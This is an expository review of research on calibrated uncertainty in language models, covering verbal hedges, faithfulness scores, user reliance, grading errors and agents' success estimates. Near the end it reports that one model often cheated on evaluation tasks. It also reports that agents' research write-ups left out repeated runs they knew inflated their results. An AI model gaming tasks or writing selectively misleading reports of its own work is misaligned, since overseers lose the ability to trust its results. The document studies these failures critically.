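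| Model | Prose, plain question | Prose, told to hedge | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.53 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.72 |

Neither numerical scores nor verbal hedges are the better measure of uncertainty for every model. Someone who tested Claude Sonnet 4 only with numbers, or GPT-5 only through its hedges, would wrongly conclude that the model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Similarly, the 1–5 score in the logic stories missed uncertainty that Qwen3-4B expressed in prose.

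Some of the AUROC may come from refusals, which the researchers counted as zero confidence. If half of a model's failures are refusals and its hedges are unrelated to whether its answers are right, it still gets an AUROC of 0.75, because every refusal ranks below every right answer. Without the refusal rates, a reader can't tell how much of Claude's 0.82 comes from the hedges. But Claude's ECE, which excludes refusals, fell from 0.54 to 0.20 when the model was told to hedge, so the wording of its answers must have changed too.

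### Scoring the faithfulness of a response

Yona and colleagues compare decisiveness with the model's internal confidence. They break a response into N assertions and calculate

faithfulness = 1 − (1/N) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

The sum runs over all the assertions. The score is 1 when every assertion sounds exactly as certain as the model is, and too much hedging lowers it by the same amount as too little. The researchers measure the model's internal confidence in the same way as the study of phrases, using 20 extra answers.

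Suppose a model writes three sentences about the Suez Canal:

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| The canal opened in 1869. | 1.00 | 1.00 (20 of 20) | 0.00 |
| Construction probably took about ten years. | 0.70 | 0.60 (12 of 20) | 0.10 |
| Ferdinand de Lesseps, who led the project, was born in 1805. | 1.00 | 0.40 (8 of 20) | 0.60 |

The average gap is 0.70/3, or about 0.23, so the faithfulness is 0.77. If the model had written that de Lesseps "may have been" born in 1805, with a decisiveness of 0.50, the score would have been 0.93. The average partly hides the problem, since 0.77 looks fairly good for a response that states a date without hedging when most of the model's other answers contradict it.

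All three sentences are true, but they would get the same score if they were false. If the model had given the wrong opening year, 1859, in all 20 extra answers, a faithful response would have to state 1859 without hedging.

Comparing models by average faithfulness would be unfair. A model that never hedges always has a decisiveness of 1, so its faithfulness on each answer equals its internal confidence. It would average 0.9 on easy questions and 0.5 on hard ones, although readers can't judge its confidence from its wording in either case. Yona and colleagues therefore sort the answers into ten levels of internal confidence, average the scores within each level, and then average the ten results. A model that always sounds certain then scores 0.5, which they use as the baseline, however hard the questions are.

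However, a model can score much higher than 0.5 without conveying anything about its uncertainty. If it gives every answer with a decisiveness of 0.5, its gap ranges from 0 to 0.5 and averages 0.25, so it scores 0.75. A score between 0.5 and 0.75 may mean that the model hedges in the right places, or just that it hedges more.

The score is also unreliable when some levels have no answers. With all ten levels filled, even the worst possible wording would score about 0.2. But *MetaFaith* reports a score of 0.00 for GPT-4o mini on one dataset, so some levels must have been empty.

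### From prompting to training

Yona and colleagues (2024) tested five models from the GPT and Gemini families on PopQA and on real search queries. None of the models hedged when asked a plain question, and their scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.57. With instructions to hedge if uncertain, the best score was 0.70, from Gemini Ultra on PopQA. Even there, decisiveness correlated only weakly with internal confidence. These models are now old, and the study used the judge that later matched human ratings poorly.

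*MetaFaith* extended the test to 16 models and ten datasets. When not told to hedge, the models averaged between 0.36 and 0.54. With the best of several simple instructions for each dataset, they averaged between 0.50 and 0.62. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet write longer prompts, which told a model that it was highly sensitive to its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging language. The table shows average scores on PopQA. The third column is for prompts that included the examples but did not mention self-awareness.

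| Model | Simple instruction | Examples only | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.69 | 0.73 |

The researchers conclude that the description of self-awareness is crucial, but the hedging examples account for at least half of the gain in every model. None of the scores is above the 0.75 that a model would get by expressing the same moderate confidence in every answer. When four models received a prompt of this kind in the 2026 study of phrases, their internal confidence differed less from one phrase to another. Both results would make sense if the prompt led the models to hedge more in general, whether or not they also hedged in the right places.

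Training has produced larger gains. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) first trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer to write a numerical confidence after each sentence. The reward depended mainly on how well these numbers matched the agreement among repeated answers. Smaller rewards for accuracy and calibration discouraged the models from improving this match while getting more answers wrong. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, then rewrote the responses with suitable hedges in place of the numbers.

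Their main innovation is to have the model predict how faithful its own numbers are. If it predicts that a share P of its sentences have a faithful number and the true share is G, they calculate

Z = 1 − (P − G)²

When a response is more faithful than the average for that question, the training method multiplies its learning signal for faithfulness by 1 + Z. The model therefore learns most from responses that were both faithful and accurately judged.

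The researchers trained on 2,000 PopQA questions and tested on ten datasets. They also revised the faithfulness score to remove a bias against models whose internal confidence covers only part of the range, so their figures are not directly comparable with the earlier ones.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, prose | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| MetaFaith prompt, prose | 0.67 | 0.63 |
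| Training without self-prediction, numbers | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Training with self-prediction, numbers | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Same, rewritten as prose | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On the same measure, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, both with MetaFaith prompts. The trained models' accuracy rose from 31% to 41% for Llama and from 55% to 57% for Qwen. On PopQA, their stated confidence matched their internal confidence at both low and high levels. This is better evidence than the average score, because a model that always sounded equally confident could not achieve it.

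It is less clear that self-prediction caused the improvement. Because Z depends on the square of the error, a model that predicts 0.8 when the true share is 0.5 still gets a multiplier of 1.91, close to the maximum of 2. For most above-average responses, the method therefore nearly doubles the weight on faithfulness, whether or not the prediction is good. The comparison in the table removes the multiplier, so it cannot separate the effect of good predictions from that of the extra weight. A fixed multiplier of about 1.9 would be a fairer control.

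The last row of the table also describes a system of two models. The second model can turn faithful numbers into faithful prose, but this does not show that the trained model would choose suitable hedges by itself. Tao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to hedge directly, using example answers whose wording matched how consistently the model answered when asked repeatedly. The AUROC of its hedges rose from 0.50 to 0.73 on search queries, but only from 0.48 to 0.58 on SimpleQA, although the 200 training questions came from SimpleQA.

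### What repeated answers can miss

All of these faithfulness scores treat agreement among repeated answers as the model's real confidence. With 20 extra answers, the standard error of that estimate is 11 points if the true rate of agreement is 50%. The judge adds more error. If GPT-5's typical error of 16.7 points were random, a perfectly faithful model would score only about 0.84 on such answers, so a score somewhat below 1 need not indicate a fault in the model.

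The result also depends on what counts as agreement. Yona and colleagues lower the internal confidence of an assertion only when another answer contradicts it. *MetaFaith* counts the extra answers that support the assertion and gives half credit for those that don't mention the matter. Suppose a model invents a detail that appears in none of its other answers. The first rule gives that detail an internal confidence of 1, and the *MetaFaith* rule gives it 0.5. The difference is small for one-line answers and much larger for long ones with many claims.

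*MetaFaith* uses repeated answers to measure uncertainty, partly because other measures matched the models' wording poorly in early tests. This is a reasonable way to find a usable measure, but it makes the models' wording more likely to appear faithful, since the same hedges might not match the models' other internal signals.

### How people act on hedged answers

Even a perfectly faithful response fails if readers misunderstand it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, studied how people respond to models' wording. They asked 25 people about the capitals of little-known countries and showed them only the opening of an AI system's reply, such as "I think it's…". Participants chose whether to rely on the system or look up the answer later. These are approximate figures:

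| Opening of the reply | Participants who relied on it |
|---|---|
| Expressed certainty ("I'm certain it's…") | 90% |
| Plain statement ("It's…") | 90% |
| Expressed doubt ("I'm not sure, maybe it's…") | 10% |

People treated a plain statement as a confident one, and models rarely hedged unless told to. In the same study, nine models from 2023 expressed certainty or doubt in only about 5% of their answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. When the researchers prompted them to express their confidence, 47% of the answers that expressed certainty were wrong. The researchers trace part of the problem to training on human feedback, because raters tend to prefer responses that don't express doubt.

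Zhou and colleagues also tested whether people learn from experience. New participants played 50 rounds, earning a point for relying on a right answer, losing one for relying on a wrong answer, and scoring nothing for looking the answer up. In one version, the system expressed certainty only when it was right and doubt only when it was wrong. After about 20 rounds, participants relied on 99% of the certain answers and about 1% of the doubtful ones.

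The researchers call this version calibrated, but it is much easier to use than real calibrated hedges. If "probably" means 70%, three in ten answers with that word should be wrong, but a player should still rely on it under these payoffs. Participants instead learned a code with two values, each of which was always reliable. The researchers also removed the 20% of participants with the lowest scores to exclude people who were not trying, and this removal would raise the averages.

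In another version, the system expressed certainty about five wrong answers during the first 20 rounds and made no such mistakes afterwards. Participants scored lower in the early rounds, as expected, but also in the later ones. A few confident errors can therefore make people worse at using the system's hedges, even after those hedges become accurate.

Tao and colleagues cite other, more encouraging user studies by Kim and colleagues (2024) and Xu and colleagues (2025), which found that people rely more on an AI system when it seems more confident, and that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy.

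Recent work on faithful wording has mostly asked people which responses they prefer. In the *MetaFaith* study, raters chose responses written with its prompts 83% of the time over those written with a simple instruction to hedge. For the 2026 training method, raters judged variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context, and preferred its rewritten prose to an earlier training method's in 95% to 98% of comparisons. A reader can find a hedge natural and helpful and still take it to mean 90% when the model's confidence is 60%. To test whether readers interpret hedges correctly, researchers would have to ask them how likely they think each answer is, or let them decide whether to rely on it, and compare these estimates or decisions with the model's confidence.

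## Open-ended tasks: what is the confidence about?

When a model answers "1869", the confidence field beside it refers to one short answer that is either right or wrong. An essay, a research report or a piece of software contains many things that could be right or wrong, and graders may disagree about them. A "yes" beside such work is hard to interpret even if the evaluator has stated a threshold, because it could refer to any of several things. A 0–100 scale doesn't help, because the same is true of a number.

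### One claim, the whole text or the task

Suppose a model writes a report containing five independent claims, each with a 90% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If the threshold for confidence is 75%, the model should write "confident: yes" beside every claim and "confident: no" beside the report as a whole. With twenty such claims, the chance that all are true falls to 12%. For that chance to be 90%, each claim would need to be about 99.5% likely.

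Claims in real texts are rarely independent. Suppose each report makes five claims, and each claim has a 90% chance of being right. If the five claims in a report rest on one source and are either all right or all wrong, the whole report is right 90% of the time. If no report ever contains more than one error, the whole report is right only 50% of the time. A model could be perfectly calibrated on single claims in either case, so its confidence in the claims does not determine how confident it should be in the report.

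The same problem affects agents, which are models that carry out a task over many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, show that calibration at each step does not imply calibration over the whole run. Each step builds on the agent's earlier output, so the errors are related. *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) considers using the last, the average or the lowest step confidence as the figure for the whole run. If our five claims were five steps that all had to succeed, all three methods would give 90%, although the run would succeed only 59% of the time.

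Success at the task is also a separate matter, because a report can get all five facts right and still not answer the user's question. An evaluator therefore has to tell the model which of these its confidence should refer to.

### Answers that are partly right

Hsu, Braylan and colleagues (2025), in *Instance-level Performance Prediction for Long-form Generation Tasks*, point out an ambiguity that earlier researchers had noticed. A confidence of 80% in a long answer could mean an 80% chance that the answer is entirely correct, or certainty that 80% of it is correct. If four of the answer's five claims are true, the squared error of the stated confidence is 0.64 on the first reading and zero on the second.

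Most researchers avoid the ambiguity by turning long answers into right or wrong ones. Hsu and colleagues list several methods, including matching the text to the nearest multiple-choice option, searching it for an expected phrase, splitting it into small claims, and counting any partial-credit score above a cut-off as correct. The choice affects what a calibrated model should say. For the five-claim report, all of these numbers are correct:

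| What the confidence refers to | Correct report |
|---|---|
| All five claims are true | 59% |
| Expected share of true claims | 90% |
| At least four of the five are true | 92% |

An evaluator can also keep partial credit when scoring answers. *When Models Know When They Do Not Know* (Hao, Lu and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration as agreement between a model's confidence and the average score from a verifier, which can give any score from 0 to 1. For code, the verifier might run the program and check its output. But with graded scores, a confidence of 0.5 could mean either that the model is sure its answer is half right or that it considers scores of 0 and 1 equally likely.

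### When the grader is wrong

A calibration test also needs correct grades, which are hard to get even for short answers to open questions. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) had two models answer factual questions and state their confidence. For each model and dataset, they chose the raw confidence, a recalibrated version of it or a constant, whichever had the lowest Brier score. When they graded by exact matching against a list of reference answers, the chosen measures beat raw confidence by 0.239 on 141 held-out answers. When people graded the same answers, the chosen measures were 0.103 worse than raw confidence (95% interval 0.033 to 0.166).

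Exact matching had rejected 48 of the 115 correct answers, many of them because of their wording, and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. Accuracy therefore appeared to be 48% when it was really 82%, and recalibrating to those grades lowered the confidence too far. For one correct answer, the raw confidence was 1.00 and the recalibrated confidence was 0.72:

| Grade given to the answer | Squared error of 1.00 | Squared error of 0.72 |
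|---|---|---|
| Right (correct grade) | 0 | 0.08 |
| Wrong (grading error) | 1 | 0.52 |

The grading error moved the comparison by 0.56 in favour of the lower confidence. In general, if measures *a* and *b* give an answer confidences *p*ₐ and *p*_b, the grader gives it a score *s* and the true score is *Y*, the difference between their squared errors shifts by

−2(*p*ₐ − *p*_b)(*s* − *Y*)

A negative shift favours *a*. Grading errors have no effect where the two measures agree, and errors in both directions can cancel out. The errors from exact matching all went the same way and always favoured the less confident measure. We therefore can't tell from a grader's average error rate whether it will bias the comparison.

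Choosing the wrong measure would affect users. At a confidence threshold of 0.8, using the chosen measures instead of raw confidence withheld 57.4 more correct answers per 100, but only 7.8 more wrong ones. On new questions, though, the chosen measures' disadvantage under human grading shrank to 0.017 and could have been due to chance.

Meyer and colleagues had the same problem in their trivia test. In one reference answer, the tennis player Jimmy Connors had ten Grand Slam titles, so the correct answer, eight, was marked wrong. Correcting such cases and dropping one disputed question raised DeepSeek's measured accuracy from 86% to 90.9%. Without the corrections, the model's justified confidence in those answers would have looked like overconfidence.

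Feng and colleagues propose a grading form called FactForm. One language model searches Wikipedia using only the question and writes a short factual note, so the answer under review can't influence the evidence. A judging model then answers a fixed series of multiple-choice questions about the answer, and a program converts its choices into a score:

| What the judge finds | Score |
|---|---|
| No real answer | 0 |
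| Several candidate answers | 0.25 |
| Answer matches a reference | 1 |
| No match, but the note supports the answer | 1 |
| No match, and the note contradicts the answer | 0 |
| Less specific answer, note silent | 0.85 |
| Partial answer, note silent | 0.6 |
| Different answer, note silent; judge thinks it right, is unsure, or thinks it wrong | 0.75, 0.5 or 0 |

A false statement about what the question asks cuts the score to a quarter. The judge's estimate of how likely a careful fact-checker is to accept the answer makes up 10% of the final grade.

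On 998 new answers, of which people graded 400, FactForm had an average error of 0.077, with correct and incorrect answers weighted equally. The best of eight other graders had 0.112. The improvement came from answers that the reference lists had wrongly rejected. On answers that the dataset had marked correct, a simpler judge that saw only the references did better (0.192 against 0.244). It is also unclear whether FactForm leads to better choices between confidence measures. In the one test on new data, it narrowly failed to pick the measure that human grades favoured. The form is meant for a short answer to a single question, and Feng and colleagues have not tested it on long texts.

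### Claims that matter more than others

Suppose a model writes five sentences about a drug and gives 90% confidence in each. Four are true, but the one stating the dose is wrong. The Brier score is (4 × 0.01 + 0.81)/5 = 0.17. If the model adds fifteen true but trivial sentences with 100% confidence, the score improves to 0.04, although the text is just as dangerous.

Weighting the claims by importance would prevent this. If the dose carries half the total weight, the score is about 0.41 with or without the padding. But a doctor and a historian of medicine would set the weights differently. Weights also don't help when the text leaves out an important claim, such as the dose, because there is no sentence about it to score.

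### A number after every sentence

The most direct way to extend a confidence field to long text is to repeat it. In *LoVeC*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained two models, with 8 and 9 billion parameters, to write a confidence score from 0 to 10 after each sentence. During training, a fact-checking model compared each sentence with evidence and graded its accuracy on the same scale. The reward was highest when the two scores matched, and it fell steeply for confident errors. The confidence reward did not penalise a sentence just for being false, so a model could earn a high reward for a false sentence by giving it a low score.

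To compare methods fairly, the researchers had each one rate the same fixed text, sentence by sentence. These are the results for Llama 3 8B on biographies, a set it had not trained on:

| Confidence measure | Brier score | Calibration error | Rank correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence without training | 0.212 | 0.253 | 0.11 |
| Agreement among repeated texts | 0.200 | 0.295 | 0.64 |
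| LoVeC | 0.085 | 0.042 | 0.65 |

Training greatly improved stated confidence on every measure. LoVeC was much better calibrated than agreement among repeated texts but ranked the sentences only slightly better, and the same was true on the other two datasets. Agreement is not designed to be a probability, and recalibrating it on past results might have closed much of the calibration gap. LoVeC's clearer advantage is speed, as it was about 20 times faster than generating and comparing several texts. Combining LoVeC with agreement raised the rank correlation by about 5 points on average.

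LoVeC requires a confidence score after each sentence, but a sentence can contain several claims. If a sentence states two facts and one is wrong, a score of 5 is ambiguous in the way described above. The confidence reward also counts every sentence equally and covers only factual accuracy.

Meyer and colleagues tried a similar format without training. DeepSeek wrote five checkable claims about each of 20 people, with a confidence for each claim. A second model compared the claims with Wikipedia and marked 20 as contradicted, but the researchers rechecked those by hand and overturned 15. After this correction, the articles supported 83 claims, contradicted 5, and neither supported nor contradicted 12. Average confidence was 92% for the supported claims and 83% for the contradicted ones. The AUROC was 0.884, but five false claims are too few for a reliable estimate. The researchers rechecked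 only the claims marked as contradicted, so they could have missed claims that the second model had wrongly marked as supported.

### Long reasoning with a short final answer

An evaluator can also let a model write at length and grade only its conclusion. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, built a benchmark this way from seven sets of science and mathematics questions. It contains 685,000 responses from up to 20 models. Responses ranged from an average of 286 tokens on simple arithmetic problems to 2,403 on expert science questions. For multiple-choice sets, the model used a separate response to judge whether each option was correct.

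The researchers compared four confidence measures on the same responses. Stated confidence clustered on a few high values and, in ordinary chat models, had no relation to accuracy. Reasoning models did slightly better, most clearly the gpt-oss family on the hardest sets. A measure built from token probabilities also did badly, as did the probability a model gave to "true" when it judged its own response. Only the fourth measure, how much ten responses agreed on the final answer, was well calibrated.

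The benchmark summarizes these results by grouping responses by confidence and correlating each group's confidence with its accuracy. It counts all groups equally, so a group of three responses matters as much as a group of 3,000. And because the summary is a correlation, a confidence measure that was always 20 points too high could still get a perfect result. Müller and colleagues also publish the calibration curves and ECE, which would reveal such an error.

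The confidence in this benchmark refers only to the final answer, so a response that reaches the right number through two errors that cancel out counts as fully correct. On questions with four options, a model that rejected every option would be right 75% of the time, so the test measures confidence in judging a supplied answer more than in producing one. The researchers excluded methods that rate individual claims because these don't give a single score per response. The method that worked best would be hard to apply to an essay, which has no short final answer to compare across versions.

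### What readers can predict from the text

In 2024, Neil Band and colleagues proposed linguistic calibration, which judges a text by the forecasts readers make from it. They used reinforcement learning to train models to express uncertainty in ordinary prose, with phrases such as "I believe".

Suppose a reader gives a bridge a 50% chance of opening by 2030, then raises the estimate to 80% after reading a model's report. If the bridge opens in time, the reader's squared error falls from 0.25 to 0.04. If it doesn't, the error rises to 0.64. Averaging these changes over many readers and questions shows whether the reports help readers make better forecasts.

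The text doesn't need a confidence field, and the evaluator doesn't have to divide it into claims. Readers interpret the hedges themselves, so the evaluator needn't assign each phrase a number or, as Wang and colleagues do, a distribution. The evaluator accounts for importance by choosing which questions to ask. For example, a wrong drug dose affects the result if the evaluator asks about the dose.

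The writer can use any format, but the reader has to answer set questions with probabilities. Readers who already know the subject may forecast well even after reading a bad text, so the evaluator also needs their estimates from before they read it. Zhang and colleagues left linguistic calibration out of their comparison because they considered verbal expressions of uncertainty unsuitable for automated measurement.

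### An interval for quality

Hsu and colleagues keep a numerical report but use it to predict the score that an evaluation metric will give an output, together with a range that should contain the score 95% of the time. Their benchmark covers summaries, translations, code and other long outputs from Llama 3.2. An answer that is almost certainly half right might get a range from 0.45 to 0.55, whereas one that could be perfect or worthless would get a range from 0 to 1.

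Counting how often the range contains the score is not enough, because a range from 0 to 1 always does. The benchmark therefore uses the continuous ranked probability score, which averages the Brier scores for the question "Is the quality at or below *x*?" over all values of *x* from 0 to 1. The table compares a prediction of exactly 0.8 with one spread evenly from 0.6 to 1 (lower is better):

| True quality | Exactly 0.8 | Spread from 0.6 to 1 |
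|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

The precise prediction does better when it is right, and the cautious one loses less when quality is lower than expected.

The more successful method used a regression to predict a score and range from either the model's stated confidence or the agreement among several outputs. As few as 16 scored examples were enough for useful predictions. Results were inconsistent when a language model predicted the score and range directly. The study therefore shows that confidence measures can help predict quality, but not that a model can reliably state such a range itself.

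The method needs a metric and past outputs with known scores. The metrics in this benchmark compare each output with a reference text. A good essay that takes a different approach from the reference could get a low score, and a predicted range that correctly included that score would still misrepresent the essay's quality.

### Agents before, during and after a task

For an agent, the most useful report is often its estimated chance of completing the whole task. Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested such estimates in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, using 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, which require changes averaging 107 lines across four files. One agent did the work, and another built on the same model estimated the chance of success. Before the work began, the estimating agent could read the existing code but not run it. During the work, it saw the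 steps so far, and afterwards it saw the finished change.

| Model | Tasks completed | Estimate 25% of the way through | Estimate 75% of the way through | Estimate afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 67% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work, but by about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed. Claude's average estimate was below its success rate three quarters of the way through the work, but more than twice that rate afterwards. The agents that gave the final estimates saw the finished code but not the steps that produced it, which may have made the work look more convincing.

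None of the estimates separated successes from failures well. The AUROCs ranged from 0.53 to 0.64 for estimates made before the work and from 0.51 to 0.58 for those made afterwards. The earlier estimates were slightly better for all three models, even though the agent had less information when it made them, but with 100 tasks these differences could be due to chance.

Telling the agent to look for bugs before giving its final estimate reduced GPT's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30 and Claude's from 0.37 to 0.24. GPT's estimates fell by about the same amount for good and bad code, so it became more cautious without getting better at finding failures. Claude's AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.64, which may be a real improvement but was not statistically significant. Newer models have since replaced all three, so these figures may not describe current agents.

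Training can improve such estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a model with 7 billion parameters to state, at every step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. As in the RLCR training method, the reward included a Brier penalty, here based on the final outcome of the attempt. These are the AUROCs on recorded runs in three simulated settings:

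| Setting | Stated confidence before training | Stated confidence after training | Step number and output length only | Trained confidence adjusted for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| Text-based games | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Online shopping | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

In two of the three settings, a predictor using only the step number and output length beat the trained confidence. The training still added something, because the adjusted figures are all above chance. In tests of four models with up to 50 steps, Lin and colleagues similarly found that agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a prediction based on the step number.

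A good AUROC can also come from recognising hard tasks. Xia and colleagues' classifier reached 0.82 by reading only the question. Hathidara therefore compared attempts at the same task as well. From the first step, the trained agent's confidence could identify which tasks it would fail, but it was much worse at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task. Its confidence would be more useful for deciding which tasks to give it than for deciding when to stop it.

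Combining estimates from different points in a run can also hide errors. Suppose an agent always states 60% confidence, but 80% of the runs still going at step 5 succeed and only 40% of those still going at step 40 do. If both steps contribute the same number of estimates, the agent looks perfectly calibrated overall, although it is overconfident by 20 points at step 40. Lin and colleagues found this kind of late overconfidence in real runs and recommend reporting calibration separately at several points.

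It can be unclear whether an agent succeeded at a task. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, describes how the evaluation organisation METR tried to measure how long a task the model could complete half the time. The model often cheated. The estimate was 11.3 hours if those attempts counted as failures, more than 270 hours if they counted as successes, and 71 hours if they were left out, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. An agent that predicted success on those tasks might or might not look overconfident, depending on how the evaluator treated the cheating.

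### Write-ups that leave things out

Agents also convey confidence when they describe their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips to invent a training method that matched a recent human one they had not seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Fable's method brought no improvement.

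Both write-ups overstated these results. The agents had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to look good by luck, and their transcripts show that both recognised this. Fable's write-up mentioned the repeated runs only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. Both write-ups barely acknowledged the existing work behind the methods and described the methods in detail, although they had little effect. Owen and Bye note that the write-ups were not directly untrue.

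A confidence score after every sentence could miss this problem. "The best run beat the baseline" may deserve a confidence of 95%, but it misleads a reader who doesn't know how many runs there were. Evaluators could detect the omission by asking readers to forecast how likely the method is to beat the baseline in a new run. Readers of these write-ups would probably have overestimated the chance.

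The test involved two agents and one research problem, so it does not show how often agents overstate their work. The agents did not report their confidence, and Owen and Bye leave open whether the agents were cheating on purpose or were confused. An agent might also make a strong claim in a write-up more because it is willing to commit to a result than because it believes the result is correct.

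### Whether the text has to become a list of claims

One view is that calibration is undefined for free-form text until someone reduces the text to propositions that a grader can judge. Hao and colleagues' definition supports a version of this view, because without a verifier's score the confidence has nothing to match. Zhang and colleagues limited LoVeC to factual accuracy partly because graders can assess it more objectively than creativity or coherence. The opposing view is that calibration can be defined using readers' decisions or quality intervals, without reducing the text to propositions.

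The opposing view is right that an evaluator doesn't have to split up the text. But both methods still need something outside the text that a grader can judge. A reader's forecast can be scored only if the question has a known outcome, and a quality interval only if the work has a score.

Tests of separate propositions can't yet measure what a text omits or emphasises, or how well its argument holds together. They also can't give a confidence for the whole text unless the evaluator knows how the errors are related. Tests based on readers cover only the questions someone thinks to ask, and their results depend on the readers. For a report about the distant future, the outcomes may not be known for years.

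Quality intervals need a score that people trust, and an expert's review may be the best one for original research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents spent six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' human authors reviewed and rejected both results. Two reviews are far too few to test calibration. Measuring a success rate near 60% to within 10 percentage points takes about 90 reviewed reports with the same stated confidence.
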